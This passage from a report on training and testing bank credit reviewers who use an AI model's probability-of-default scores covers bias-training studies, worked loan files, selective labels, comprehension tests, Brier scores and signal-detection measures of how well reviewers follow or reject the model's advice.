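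Some of the studies they cite found more benefit from training than this summary suggests. Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986) taught people in brief laboratory sessions that large samples are more reliable than small ones. Participants then reasoned better about everyday problems, including kinds the training examples had not covered. Fong and Nisbett (1991) tested people two weeks after similar training and found that the benefit for unfamiliar kinds of problem had shrunk but not disappeared.

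Dreyfuss and Hoong acknowledge that newer training can reduce particular biases, but object that it is usually specific to one bias and context. Morewedge and colleagues (2015) found that a single computer game reduced several biases by about 32% or more immediately and by at least 24% two months later. Training videos reduced them by less, about 19%, and that effect also lasted. Sellier and colleagues (2019) found that business students who had played such a game were 29% less likely to choose a poor solution that confirmed their first impression. The choice was part of a course assignment that the students didn't know was connected to the training.

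The example most relevant to lending is correlation neglect, the research term for double counting. Dreyfuss and Hoong cite Enke and Zimmermann (2019) as a case in which training had limited results. But that study also found that most participants could do the necessary calculation, and that pointing out the overlap changed their beliefs considerably. A reviewer who counts a low salary twice may likewise need a course in statistics less than a prompt to check whether the PD already includes salary.

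These studies suggest that a short lesson on one specific error can work and can last for months. None of them compared such a lesson with a simpler display, so they don't show that the lesson would work better. They also measured answers to problems or forecasts, not decisions made with an AI's advice. For those decisions, He and colleagues found that a plausible lesson could leave people worse off.

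### Training for credit staff

Nobody appears to have published a randomized trial of teaching credit staff to interpret a probability of default (PD). Dreyfuss and Hoong used a briefing and Costello and colleagues used a webinar, but neither team tested its training separately. The second experiment that Hoong and Dreyfuss registered varies the signal, not the training.

Wang, Zhang and Lu's trial came closest to giving a lesson. ASU News reports that loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate the AI's recommendations critically, but the trial didn't test encouragement on its own. In a study by He and colleagues, participants also practised criticising an AI, and afterwards they followed its good advice less often.

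Outside lending, *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (2022) describes an effort to design training materials with child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a model's risk scores have helped hotline screeners prioritise reports of maltreatment since 2016. The researchers found that the staff were thinking about immediate danger to a child, while the model predicted indirect signs of risk over a much longer period. The paper describes work in progress and does not report whether decisions improved.

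Credit reviewers could have the same misunderstanding. The car buyer's PD covers four years, but a reviewer looking at her latest bank statement may be thinking about whether she can make the first few payments. Practice with percentages would not correct this unless the training also explained which period and which kind of default the PD covers.

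## What a training programme for credit reviewers would contain

Telling reviewers what a score means is unlikely to be enough. Dreyfuss and Hoong's loan specialists gave the score too little weight despite their briefing. But none of their practice applications showed the score, so they first used it on decisions that counted. A programme should probably explain the score and have reviewers practise on files that show it.

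Some parts of such a programme have stronger evidence than others. Below, "tested" means researchers tried the lesson and measured the result, though never on credit reviewers. "Inferred" means experiments on other tasks suggest the lesson would help, and "untested" means little beyond common sense supports it.

### Six skills

| What a reviewer must be able to do | What the car buyer's reviewer should be able to say | Evidence for teaching it |
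|---|---|---|
| Name the event and the period | "12% is the chance that she fails to repay as agreed during the four years of the loan." | Untested |
| Restate the score as a frequency | "Of 100 applicants like her, about 12 will default." | Tested on textbook problems |
| Compare it with the base rate and the cutoff | "The base rate is 6%, and we decline above 10%." | Base rate: tested on forecasters, within a broader lesson. Cutoff: inferred from the coloured-dots experiment |
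| Recognise a wide uncertainty range | "Her PD could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 25%." | Inferred from hospital staff who misread such ranges |
| Know which data the model used | "It used her present salary." | Tested in demand forecasting |
| Judge whether a new fact is additional information | "Her new contract matters for repayment, and the model didn't have it." | Inferred from child-welfare screening |

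The first skill is the easiest to teach, since one sentence on the screen could state the event the score predicts and the period it covers. Lenders may still overlook it. *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* describes child-welfare staff who had in mind a different kind of risk from the one their model predicted, and who had received little or no opportunity to learn about the tool.

The last and hardest skill is combining one's own information with the model's prediction. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (2022) tested prompts that asked people to think about information an AI model couldn't observe. The prompts changed how people combined their own information with the model's prediction, but may only have made them trust the model less. Reviewers who ask what they know that the model didn't use should therefore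 also ask which of their facts it has already used. Nobody has tested this pair of questions on loan files.

*Explaining decisions made with AI* (2021), a workbook built around a recruitment tool, recommends general training for staff on how machine learning works, its limits, benefits and risks, and how to avoid both relying on it too much and distrusting it. A reviewer could learn all of this without learning what a score of 12% refers to. The warning about distrust is useful, though, because the EU's AI Act mentions only excessive reliance.

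### One referred file from start to finish

The car buyer's PD is 12% and the cutoff is 10%. Her credit record contains a single card, and because the file is so thin, the uncertainty range runs from 5% to 25%. She has also sent the bank a signed contract for a new job. A trained reviewer would work through these questions:

1. **What does the 12% mean?** Of 100 applicants like her, about 12 will fail to repay as agreed within four years. The "confidence: 88%" next to it is just 100% minus the PD, so the reviewer ignores it.
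2. **How does it compare?** It is twice the base rate and two points above the cutoff. The bank would lose an average of €120 on such a loan, so without further information the reviewer should decline.
3. **Could more information change that?** Yes, because the range extends well to both sides of the cutoff.
4. **What data did the model use?** The bank's list of inputs includes her last three payslips, her time in her present job, her account history and her Schufa score.
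5. **Is the contract additional information?** It raises her monthly pay after tax from €2,200 to €2,800, which bears on repayment, and it isn't on the list.

The reviewer asks for the complete contract and phones the new employer, who confirms the salary and the start date. The contract includes a six-month probation period, so the new job is less secure than it first appeared. The reviewer doesn't ask for more payslips or proof of rent, because the model has already used the applicant's payslips and the rent payments from her account. At the Chinese small-business lender, requests for documents that the AI had already processed were associated with worse results.

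The reviewer now has to decide how much the contract lowers her risk, but a rough answer is enough. Her odds of default are 12 to 88, or about 0.136, and the odds at the cutoff are 10 to 90, or about 0.111. The contract therefore justifies approval if it reduces her odds by at least a fifth. Halving them would give a PD of about 6%. If the probation period makes the contract only half as valuable, so that it reduces the odds by a quarter, her PD is about 9%. The reviewer approves the loan and records the reason:

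> The model estimated a 12% probability of default over four years, above the 10% cutoff, and recommended declining the application. The range was 5–25%, and the applicant has one credit account. The model used the applicant's present salary of €2,200 a month after tax, but the applicant has signed a permanent contract that pays €2,800 from 1 February, which the employer confirmed. The contract has a six-month probation period, so I gave the raise less weight. I estimated the probability of default at 6–9% and approved the application as an override.

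The estimate of the contract's effect is the weakest part of this decision. Some people react far too strongly to new evidence. In Dreyfuss and Hoong's study, specialists who did so in a puzzle about drawing balls from urns were about 13 points less accurate than the others when assessing loans without AI, although its subgroup comparisons aren't very reliable. A lender could help by having its analysts use notes like this one to estimate how borrowers with a confirmed new job have repaid.

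### A new fact that the model has already used

Another applicant asks for the same loan and also has a PD of 12%. His reviewer notices that he has worked for the same employer for nine years and takes this as a sign of stability. It may well be one, but time in the present job is on the list of inputs, so the 12% already reflects those nine years.

If the reviewer halves the odds anyway, the bank should still expect to lose €120 on the loan, even though the PD appears to be about 6% and the loan seems likely to earn more than €200.

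A better question is why his PD is so high despite the steady job. Suppose the file shows two missed card payments last autumn. The reviewer could ask him about them. A letter showing that the card company failed to collect the money would be additional information. If he has no such explanation, the reviewer declines and records the missed payments as the reason.

Some facts are only partly reflected in the PD. If an applicant got a pay rise two months ago and the model uses the average of the last three payslips, the PD already reflects two thirds of the rise. Practice files should include a few cases like this, because reviewers who have seen only clear examples may assume that the PD reflects each fact either fully or not at all.

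### How past loans can teach the wrong lesson

People learn a skill faster when they find out soon whether they were right. A reviewer who approves the car buyer's loan in December 2026 may not know until the end of 2030 whether the buyer repaid it. If the reviewer declines the loan, nobody will ever know whether she would have repaid it.

Old loans have known outcomes, which seems to solve the first problem, but they can teach reviewers something false because they include only people the bank approved. For example, a bank might approve everyone with a permanent job, but approve people with temporary jobs only if they have large savings, which the model doesn't record.

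| Applicants | Number | Decision | Defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent job | 1,000 | Approved | 80 (8%) |
| Temporary job, large savings | 200 | Approved | 10 (5%) |
| Temporary job, little or no savings | 800 | Declined | Unknown to the bank, but 200 (25%) would have defaulted |

Of all the temporary workers who applied for loans, 21% would have defaulted. But in the bank's old loans, temporary workers defaulted less often than permanent employees, so a new reviewer who studies those loans may wrongly conclude that a temporary job is a good sign.

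Overrides contribute to this problem. *Fighting Sampling Bias* explains that the gap in the data is harder to correct when staff override a score because of facts outside the model, such as when reviewers decline applicants who have a good score but also a County Court Judgment, a UK court order to pay a debt. In an extreme example in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), a decision-maker accepts only one kind of applicant and sees only good outcomes, so the data can't show whether the decision-maker is wrong about anyone else.

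*Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) gives figures from Kreditech, a German lender that made small consumer loans. Of the loans it approved in the ordinary way, 39% defaulted. It also lent to 1,967 people without scoring them, and 66% of them defaulted. Selection can't explain the whole difference, so the two groups must have differed in other ways too. Kreditech had approved about 69% of its other applicants, so even if every applicant it rejected would have defaulted, the overall default rate for those applicants would have been only 58%.

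If trainers fill the gap by marking every declined application as a default, reviewers could become too confident that past refusals were right. When the researchers trained a scoring model on the same assumption, it looked slightly better on approved loans, but its AUC among the people who had borrowed without being scored fell from 0.80 to 0.68.

### Why a warning may not be enough

People can draw the wrong conclusion from selected data even when they know how the selection works. Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2023), in *Everyday econometricians*, asked participants to invest in projects that succeeded if three ten-sided dice added up to at least 22. Participants saw one of the dice, along with the results of earlier projects. In the last five rounds, those who saw the results of all earlier projects invested 28% of the time, while those who saw only projects that other people had invested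 in invested 36% of the time. Someone who calculated the odds correctly and cared only about average profit would have invested 20% of the time.

In a second experiment, run online, about 80% of participants in the main version took the selected results at least partly at face value. Leading questions about the problem didn't help, and neither did a table showing how many projects earlier participants had invested in. People did somewhat better when the game used two dice instead of three. *What you see* (Enke, 2020) also found that people neglected how the information they received had been selected, even after some feedback.

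None of these participants were deciding on loans, but the results suggest that a slide about missing applicants won't protect reviewers from the mistake. In the first experiment, the bias disappeared when participants saw the same die that earlier investors had seen, which suggests that trainers should keep the original reviewer's notes in each practice file. In the example above, the notes would show that the temporary workers who got loans had large savings. In the same experiment, the bias grew when some of the earlier investors were computer players that were given advance information about which projects would succeed. Loans approved by a bank's best reviewers may therefore mislead a beginner the most, unless the file shows why they approved them.

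### Choosing practice files

Closed loans are good material for teaching what a PD means because they have real documents and real outcomes. Trainers should show the outcomes of whole groups, not single loans, and they have to choose the groups carefully. At the car buyer's bank, a loan with a PD of 12% exists only because a reviewer overrode the recommendation, so those loans are a highly selected group. Loans with a PD below 6% are much more representative, because the software approved all of them.

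A lender could also let trainees experience selective labels. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) used 10,459 approved home loans, simulated ten decision-makers and hid some of the outcomes to imitate the gap in a lender's data. Trainees could decide on a set of closed loans, see outcomes only for those they approved, and write down what they had learned. The trainer would then reveal the remaining outcomes. This exercise is untested, and it leaves out the applicants the bank actually declined.

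To learn about those people, the bank would have to lend to some of them. *Fighting Sampling Bias* used loans that a lender had approved at random. On average, 100 such loans would cost the car buyer's bank about €12,000 at a PD of 12% and about €60,000 at a PD of 20%. Twelve or twenty of the borrowers would also have a debt they couldn't repay, which is a serious objection to doing this only for training. A bank that already makes such loans to check its model could reuse the files.

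Simulated files avoid the wait and can include every kind of applicant. The trainer can calculate the correct PD both with and without a new fact, so trainees find out at once whether they gave the fact the right weight. But the person who writes the simulation has to decide how much a new job matters, and trainees will learn that assumption whether or not it is true.

Some evidence suggests that fast practice can change how people use a model. In *Training Towards Critical Use*, Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues (2023) gave novices quick, low-stakes practice at screening reports of child maltreatment with an AI's help. The novices came to disagree with the AI in patterns similar to those of experienced workers, and they drew on written case details that the AI didn't have. A credit reviewer has to use a job contract in much the same way. But agreement with experienced workers doesn't prove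 that the novices' decisions were right.

The same problem affects files that experts have marked. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) proposes using cases on which experts consistently agree to fill in missing outcomes. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) found in simulations that combining expert decisions with observed outcomes worked best in every case except one known failure mode. Experts can also agree because they share a prejudice. The German credit staff who turned down sound businesses after one default in the same industry might have marked each other's files as correct.

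Experts are more useful for questions that someone can check, such as whether the model used an applicant's savings, which two analysts can establish from the list of inputs. They can't establish whether someone the bank declined would have repaid. A sensible programme would therefore use closed loans to teach frequencies, simulated files to teach how much a fact should change the PD, and expert-marked files to teach what counts as additional information. No lender appears to have tested this proposal.

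### Practising on the model's errors

Lessons about the model's errors should also cover groups of applicants for whom the lender has found the PD to be too high or too low. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) suggests using real outcomes to show decision-makers where they do better or worse than the model. A lender could do this only for the kinds of applicants it approves.

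Practice files should contain model errors about as often as real files do. If the model understates the risk of self-employed applicants, and they make up a tenth of referred files, two of their files in a practice set of twenty would be enough. The hotel-review training, in which half the examples contained AI mistakes, may have led people to trust the AI too little.

The set should also include thin files with a PD below the cutoff. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that if a system marks uncertain loan recommendations with a yellow flag, a lender's staff may respond by refusing people whom the model rated as low risk. If they do this more often to members of a disadvantaged group, the flag harms the people it was meant to protect. If an applicant has a PD of 8% with a range of 3% to 20%, and the reviewer can't find out anything more, the right decision is still to approve.

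*Unequal Uncertainty* adds that a few decision-makers can recognise cases with little data and do better than the model, but nobody knows how to identify them in advance. A lender therefore has to train all its reviewers and then measure who has improved.

### Spacing, time and retraining

Psychologists have long found that people remember more when they spread practice over several sessions, but nobody has tested which spacing works best for lessons on reading a PD. One reasonable plan is a two-hour session on the six skills, followed by five practice files a week for two months and a short refresher every quarter. These numbers are guesses that a lender should adjust once it has results from its own staff.

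Reviewers should first practise without a time limit and then within the time they have at work. Dreyfuss and Hoong's specialists needed less than a minute per application, but they made no phone calls. The reviewer handling the car buyer's application has perhaps ten minutes. If trained reviewers can't check a contract and call an employer in that time, the lender has to give them longer or refer fewer files to them.

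Reviewers need a short lesson when the cutoff changes. If the bank starts to lose €6,900 on each default instead of €5,400, its cutoff falls from 10% to 8%. Reviewers need to know why it changed and to practise on applicants scored between 8% and 10%, whom the bank would previously have approved.

Reviewers need retraining when the bank adopts a new model, because its inputs may differ. Suppose the next model uses employment contracts as an input and gives an applicant with a new job a PD of 12%. A reviewer who learned from the car buyer's case might halve the odds and approve, although the PD already takes the contract into account. Without retraining, the reviewer wouldn't know that this adjustment, which was correct under the old model, is now wrong. Retraining takes work, since experts often write training material for one specific use, according to MIT News. No study appears to have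 tested when or how to retrain credit reviewers, but doing it before they use the new model is an obvious precaution.

### Faults that training cannot repair

It is much safer to correct a model's scores before training reviewers on them than to teach reviewers to adjust the scores themselves. If a model gives a PD of 8% to people who default at a rate of 12%, the lender could teach reviewers to add half to every score, but each reviewer would do this a little differently, and some would forget. When the analysts later corrected the model, reviewers who kept the habit would read a correct 12% as 18%.

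Reviewers also can't learn to interpret a number that nobody has defined. If the software vendor can't explain what "confidence: 88%" measures, a trainer can only guess, and the lender should remove the figure from the screen. Reviewers need a list of the model's inputs too. Without one, even a well-trained reviewer can't tell whether the car buyer's contract adds information the model didn't have.

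Other faults come from how the lender organises the work. More practice files won't remove a sales target or a reviewer's fear of being punished for an override that ends in default.

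## How to test whether reviewers understand the score

A lender that has trained its reviewers could measure whether they feel informed, can answer questions about the score, use it correctly on test cases, and make better loan decisions. Any of these can improve without the others, so a survey of how informed reviewers feel is not a reliable substitute for evidence about their loan decisions, even though the survey takes minutes and the evidence can take years.

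### More confident but less accurate

The clearest evidence of this comes from a study of consumers published by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK lenders. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) asked 8,860 adults to judge five credit-card decisions made with an algorithm's help. Participants imagined they were the applicant, read each decision and an explanation, and then accepted or challenged the decision. They earned money for correct answers.

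Two of the decisions were correct and three were wrongful refusals. In one refusal, the algorithm's data included a debt-collection account that the applicant didn't have. In the other two, the data were accurate but the algorithm ignored important facts, such as an income of £280,000.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four explanations:

| Result | All available data | Facts used and their importance | Both combined | Both, plus the exact rule |
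|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt they had enough information | 62% | 74% | 75% | 78% |
| Felt confident about disagreeing | 72% | 78% | 76% | 76% |
| Knew which fact mattered most | 67% | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| Knew what the algorithm's role was | 46% | 41% | 45% | 34% |
| Judged the decisions correctly | 82% | 79% | 78% | 75% |

People who saw the exact rule were the most likely to feel they had enough information, but they were the worst at judging the decisions. Only 31% of them challenged the refusal that ignored the £280,000 income, compared with 51% of those who saw all the available data. Belton and colleagues suggest that seeing a rule encourages people to check whether the algorithm followed it instead of asking whether the rule makes sense.

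The experiment didn't measure loan decisions, and the researchers counted a decision as correct if it matched their own prediction of missed payments. Three of the algorithm's five decisions were wrong, far more than a lender would tolerate, so people whose trust in the algorithm increased lost more accuracy than they would in ordinary work.

In Papantonis and Belle's income task, explanations improved people's scores on a questionnaire about the model, but the gains in accuracy didn't depend on explanations. People can also make good decisions when their understanding is poor. The hospital staff in Rollwagen and colleagues' study nearly always picked the right days to change their plans, although they often misread the uncertainty bands.

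### Questions that reveal a misreading

The wrong answers to a comprehension question should match mistakes that people really make, so that a trainer knows what to correct. These examples use the car buyer's file and similar ones:

| Question | Right answer | Wrong answer | Mistake it detects |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does her PD of 12% mean? | Of 100 applicants like her, about 12 will fail to repay as agreed within four years | She will miss about 12% of her payments | Confusing a probability with an amount |
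| What does "confidence: 88%" add? | Nothing, because it is 100% minus the PD | The model is 88% sure that her PD is 12% | Confusing the chance of repayment with certainty about the PD |
| The base rate is 6%. What is the best estimate of her risk from the model alone? | 12% | 9% | Averaging the PD with a base rate it already reflects |
| Another applicant has a PD of 12% and nine years in his job, which the model used. What is his risk? | 12% | 8% | Counting the same fact twice |
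| An applicant has a PD of 8% and a range of 3% to 20%. You can't find out more. What do you do? | Approve | Decline | Treating uncertainty as extra risk |
| A borrower with a PD of 5% has defaulted. Was the approval a mistake? | One loan can't show that | Yes | Judging a decision by its outcome |

A lender can find realistic wrong answers by asking a few reviewers to explain the score in their own words.

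Poorly chosen answer options make test results hard to interpret. In the FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025), the correct answer to a question about the algorithm's role was that it compares the applicant with similar profiles and flags risky ones for manual review. One wrong option was almost identical but left out the comparison. Someone could choose it and still judge every application well, so the low scores on this question may be a poor measure of people's ability to use the explanation.

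### Changing only the score

A reviewer who answers every question correctly may still ignore the score when reading a full file. To test this, a lender can prepare two copies of a file that differ only in the PD, say 7% and 13%, and randomly assign each reviewer one copy. If both groups approve the loan equally often, the score isn't influencing them.

Asking reviewers for their own estimate of the PD gives a more precise result. Suppose the average estimate is 9% among reviewers shown a PD of 7%, and 11% among those shown 13%. The odds of default implied by the score roughly doubled, but those implied by the reviewers' estimates rose by only a quarter. In Li and Steyvers' model, this is a sensitivity of about 0.3, where 1 means taking the score at face value.

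The lender can change other parts of the file in the same way:

- If "PD: 12%" becomes "88% chance of repayment", decisions should stay the same.
- If the PD stays at 8% but its range widens from 7–9% to 2–25%, reviewers should make more enquiries, but their estimate should stay at 8% until they learn something.
- If the PD stays at 12% but the applicant has nine years in the job instead of one, and the model used that fact, the estimate should also stay the same. A reviewer who lowers it is counting the job twice.

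No reviewer should see both the high-score and low-score copies of a file, because comparing them would reveal the test. A small team can use many files and alternate which copy each reviewer gets, so that everyone sees some high scores and some low ones.

### Planting errors

Reviewers also need to notice when a score is based on wrong data. In a planted-error test, the payslip might show €2,200 a month while the list of model inputs shows €1,200. A reviewer who spots this should correct the input and rerun the model, since guessing how much the mistake affects the score could introduce another error.

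At least 92% of the FCA's participants in every group challenged the decision based on a wrong data entry. Reviewers would probably catch fewer errors, because the participants had been warned that the algorithm could make errors and had only a few lines of data to check. A lender will get a more realistic result by mixing an occasional planted error into ordinary work. It should also count how often reviewers report errors in files that have none, since someone who queries everything will find every planted error.

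*Human review*, part of the audit guidance from the ICO, the UK's data-protection regulator, lists a similar exercise as an option. This "mystery shopping" involves giving reviewers deliberately misleading information to check that their input is meaningful. Test files should use invented applicants, and the lender has to remove the files before they trigger a payment or a letter.

### A judgement before and after the score

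If a reviewer and the model both favour declining an application, the reviewer may have followed the model or reached the same view independently. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can infer reliance from a case where the person's first decision matched the AI's advice. A lender therefore has to record the reviewer's initial view before showing them the score.

Most researchers who measure whether people rely on AI appropriately now have participants decide once before seeing its advice and again afterward. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance, 20 of which used this method. Only two of the 22 used participants with relevant expertise, so the method is better established than any particular result for professionals.

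For the car buyer, a reviewer might estimate 20% from the application form, 12% after seeing the PD, and 7% after confirming the new contract. The final 7% alone wouldn't show how much of the change came from the score and how much from the contract.

Asking reviewers to first record an estimate takes time and may change their decisions, either by making them think harder or cling to their first impression. A lender could ask for estimates on a random sample of files and check whether decisions on those files differ from the rest.

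### The Brier score

The Brier score measures how close probability estimates come to what happened. For each loan, it takes the difference between the estimated PD and the outcome, which is 1 for default and 0 for repayment, and squares it. The score is the average of these squares over all the loans, and lower is better.

| Reviewer's estimate | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Repaid | (0.05 − 0)² = 0.0025 |
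| 10% | Repaid | (0.10 − 0)² = 0.0100 |
| 20% | Repaid | (0.20 − 0)² = 0.0400 |
| 40% | Defaulted | (0.40 − 1)² = 0.3600 |

The squared differences add up to 0.4125, so the Brier score is 0.4125/4, or about 0.103. One of the four borrowers defaulted, and a reviewer who estimated 25% for each would have scored 0.188. This reviewer did better by giving the highest estimate to the borrower who defaulted.

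When reviewers are scored against real outcomes, luck accounts for most of the score. For borrowers whose true risk is 12%, a reviewer who correctly estimates 12% scores 0.1056 on average, and one who estimates 6% scores 0.1092. Detecting this 3% difference would take a very large number of loans, although at the car buyer's bank the lower estimate would make an unprofitable loan look profitable. Simulated files avoid this problem because the trainer knows their true PD.

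A lender should record each reviewer's decision as well as their estimate of the risk. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, reanalysed an experiment on predicting whether offenders would be arrested again, and found that people did better at giving a probability than at choosing yes or no. A reviewer could likewise estimate the risk well but apply the cutoff badly.

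### Why agreement rates mislead

Lenders can easily count how often reviewers agree with the model, but this doesn't show whether the reviewers were right to agree. Suppose two reviewers each decide 100 test cases with known correct answers, and the model is right on 80 of them. The correct answer for a loan is the best decision given everything in the file, regardless of what later happens to the borrower.

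Reviewer A follows 76 of the AI's 80 right recommendations and 16 of its 20 wrong ones. A agrees with the AI 92% of the time and is right on 80 cases, including the four where A rejected a wrong recommendation. Reviewer B follows 74 of the right recommendations and eight of the wrong ones. B agrees with the AI only 82% of the time but is right on 86 cases.

A manager who judged reviewers by agreement would prefer A, who did no better than the AI alone. Low agreement isn't a good sign either. A reviewer who followed 60 of the 80 right recommendations and all 20 wrong ones would have 80% agreement, close to B's, but only 60% accuracy.

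On 100 cases, a six-point gap in accuracy could easily be due to chance. One reviewer followed wrong advice 16 times out of 20 and the other eight, which is harder to explain by chance. The test set therefore needs enough cases where the AI is wrong, even if that means a higher share of errors than in the practice files.

### Telling good advice from bad

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat human oversight as a problem of signal detection, a method that psychologists use to separate how well people can tell two things apart from their general tendency to say yes. For AI advice, the hit rate *H* is the share of right recommendations that a person follows, and the false-alarm rate *F* is the share of wrong ones. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), an experiment comparing ways of presenting AI assistance, gives the usual formulas:

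*d′* = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ × [*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)]

*Z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, where 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 20% becomes −0.84. A higher *d′* means the person is better at telling right advice from wrong. A negative *c* means the person tends to follow advice, and a positive *c* means they tend to reject it.

Reviewer A has a *d′* of 0.8 and a *c* of −1.2, while Reviewer B has a *d′* of 1.7 and a *c* of −0.6. Both tend to follow the AI, which is sensible when it is right four times out of five, but B is much better at noticing its mistakes.

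*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) found much weaker results among people who had first disagreed with an AI. It analysed ten datasets from medicine, misinformation and other fields, none of them about lending. People adopted the AI's answer in 34% of cases where it was right and 20% of cases where it was wrong. These averages imply a *d′* of about 0.4 and a *c* of about 0.6, so people were poor at telling good advice from bad and rejected advice too often.

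Berger and colleagues also give a formula for how accurate a person will be with an AI's help. In this formula, *p* is the person's accuracy alone, *q* is the AI's accuracy, and *H* and *F* cover only cases where the two disagree:

accuracy = *pq* + *p*(1 − *q*)(1 − *F*) + (1 − *p*)*qH*

A reviewer who is right 70% of the time alone, working with an AI that is right 80% of the time, would reach an accuracy of about 75% with a hit rate of 34% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. Always following the AI would be more accurate. If training raised the hit rate to 60% without raising the false-alarm rate, accuracy would reach about 82%. The formula assumes that the reviewer and the AI make mistakes independently. Reviewers who read the same application form as the model will probably share some of its mistakes and gain less.

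### Following too often, or on the wrong files

Suppose the lender had also recorded A's and B's first judgements:

| Result on 100 cases | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Right before seeing the AI's advice | 72 | 76 |
| Switched to the AI's answer when only the AI was right | 16 of 20 | 12 of 18 |
| Kept own answer when only the reviewer was right | 4 of 12 | 12 of 14 |
| Right at the end | 80 | 86 |

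Raees and Papangelis call the share of correct switches relative AI reliance, which is 80% for A and 67% for B. The share of correct answers kept is relative self-reliance, which is 33% for A and 86% for B. A lender that measured only how often reviewers accept good advice would again prefer A.

Guo and colleagues divide the remaining mistakes into two kinds. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong cases. Both reviewers at first disagreed with the AI on 32 cases. Resolving all of A's disagreements correctly would give 92 correct cases. The AI was right on only 20 of the 32, but A switched to its answer on 24, so even the best choice of 24 would include four mistakes and give 88 correct cases. A got 80 right, and so lost four cases by following the AI too often and another eight by following it on the wrong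 cases.

B followed the AI on 14 of the 32 cases, although the AI was right on 18. B lost four cases by following it too rarely and four more by choosing badly when to follow it. Telling A to trust the AI less would therefore address only a third of A's lost cases, and telling B to do so would make B's results worse.

These figures compare the reviewers with someone who knew every answer, which overstates what anyone could achieve. Guo and colleagues also calculate a more cautious benchmark from patterns in the data. When they reanalyzed one experiment, they found that people had followed the AI somewhat too often, as the original researchers had said, but nearly all the loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

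Guo and colleagues also argue for measuring the cost of mistakes instead of just counting them. At the car buyer's bank, wrongly approving an applicant costs an average of €120 if the true PD is 12% and €1,200 if it is 30%, but a count would weight both mistakes equally.

### What live overrides can show

Test cases can't show how reviewers behave with real customers and a full queue, so a lender should also monitor overrides. The ICO's guidance recommends logging overrides and the reasons for them. These records take much longer to become useful than managers might expect.

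One default is almost no evidence that a reviewer misunderstands the score, and even a few may be weak evidence. A reviewer who approves 20 loans that each have an 8% risk has an 81% chance of at least one default and a 7% chance of four or more. If 14 equally good reviewers each approve 20 such loans, we should expect about one of them to have a default rate of at least 20% by bad luck alone.

Comparing groups of loans takes large numbers. At the car buyer's bank, overrides are profitable at a default rate of 8% but not at 12%. Suppose the bank wants to know whether training moved the rate from 12% to 8%. It accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference that isn't there, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% power). The number of loans it needs in each group is:

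(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.08 × 0.92 + 0.12 × 0.88) / (0.12 − 0.08)² ≈ 880

The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance. A reviewer who approves five loans a week by override would need about three and a half years to reach 880 loans, and the last borrowers would then still have four years left to repay. To tell 8% from 10%, the bank would need about 3,200 loans per group. Override records can therefore help evaluate a large department, but seldom a single reviewer.

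The records also leave out applicants whom reviewers declined, a problem known as selective labels. Suppose one reviewer approves 10 of 100 referred applicants and 4% of borrowers like these default, while another approves 50 and 8% default. The first reviewer has half the default rate, but the bank expects to earn less from that reviewer's loans (€3,600) than from the second reviewer's (€6,000). If the bank assigns files randomly, it can at least compare approval rates fairly. A colleague can also reread a sample of declined files without seeing the original decision. This may reveal facts the reviewer missed, but it can't show who would have repaid.

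### Checks by applicant group

A reviewer can do well overall but treat the same score differently for different groups, for example by accepting a PD of 8% for salaried applicants and doubting it for self-employed ones. A lender should therefore calculate hit rates, false-alarm rates and average estimates for each group separately.

In test files, the lender can change an applicant's name or sex and leave everything else the same. If reviewers then approve the man more often than the woman at the same PD, the difference isn't due to the score. But if the AI is wrong on 20 of 100 test cases and half of those involve women, only 10 cases remain for measuring how reviewers handle wrong advice about women. With so few cases, combining results from the whole team is more reliable than comparing individuals.

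These tests detect unequal treatment by reviewers, not bias in the model, so they don't replace calibration checks for each group.

### When reviewers work to the measure

Reviewers will adapt to any measure that affects their pay. If the lender rewards agreement with the model, they can accept every recommendation, and if it judges them by default rates, they can decline borderline applicants. They may also share the answers to a quiz that never changes.

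*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the EU's data-protection supervisor (EDPS), also warns that staff may avoid overrides because they fear the consequences. Such staff may follow the model even on a test case where its error is obvious.

A lender can reduce these problems by using new files in every test, looking at several measures together, and keeping individual results out of bonus calculations. Reviewers should know that planted errors exist, but not which files contain them.

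### After a failed test

The lender should decide what counts as failure before testing anyone. In its guidance, the ICO tells organisations to document the sample size, target accuracy and acceptable tolerance, and to report the results to senior management. One weak result from a short test is a reason to test again with different files.

The right response depends on who failed and how. If most of the team thinks "confidence: 88%" describes certainty about the PD, the lender should remove the figure or rename it. If one reviewer keeps counting salary twice, a short lesson on that mistake makes more sense than repeating the whole course, and a colleague should recheck that reviewer's recent decisions. Reviewers who do well on untimed tests but badly at work may need more time or different targets. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists insufficient training, poor interfaces, too little time,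 and lapses of attention or motivation among the reasons people miss signs of a problem.

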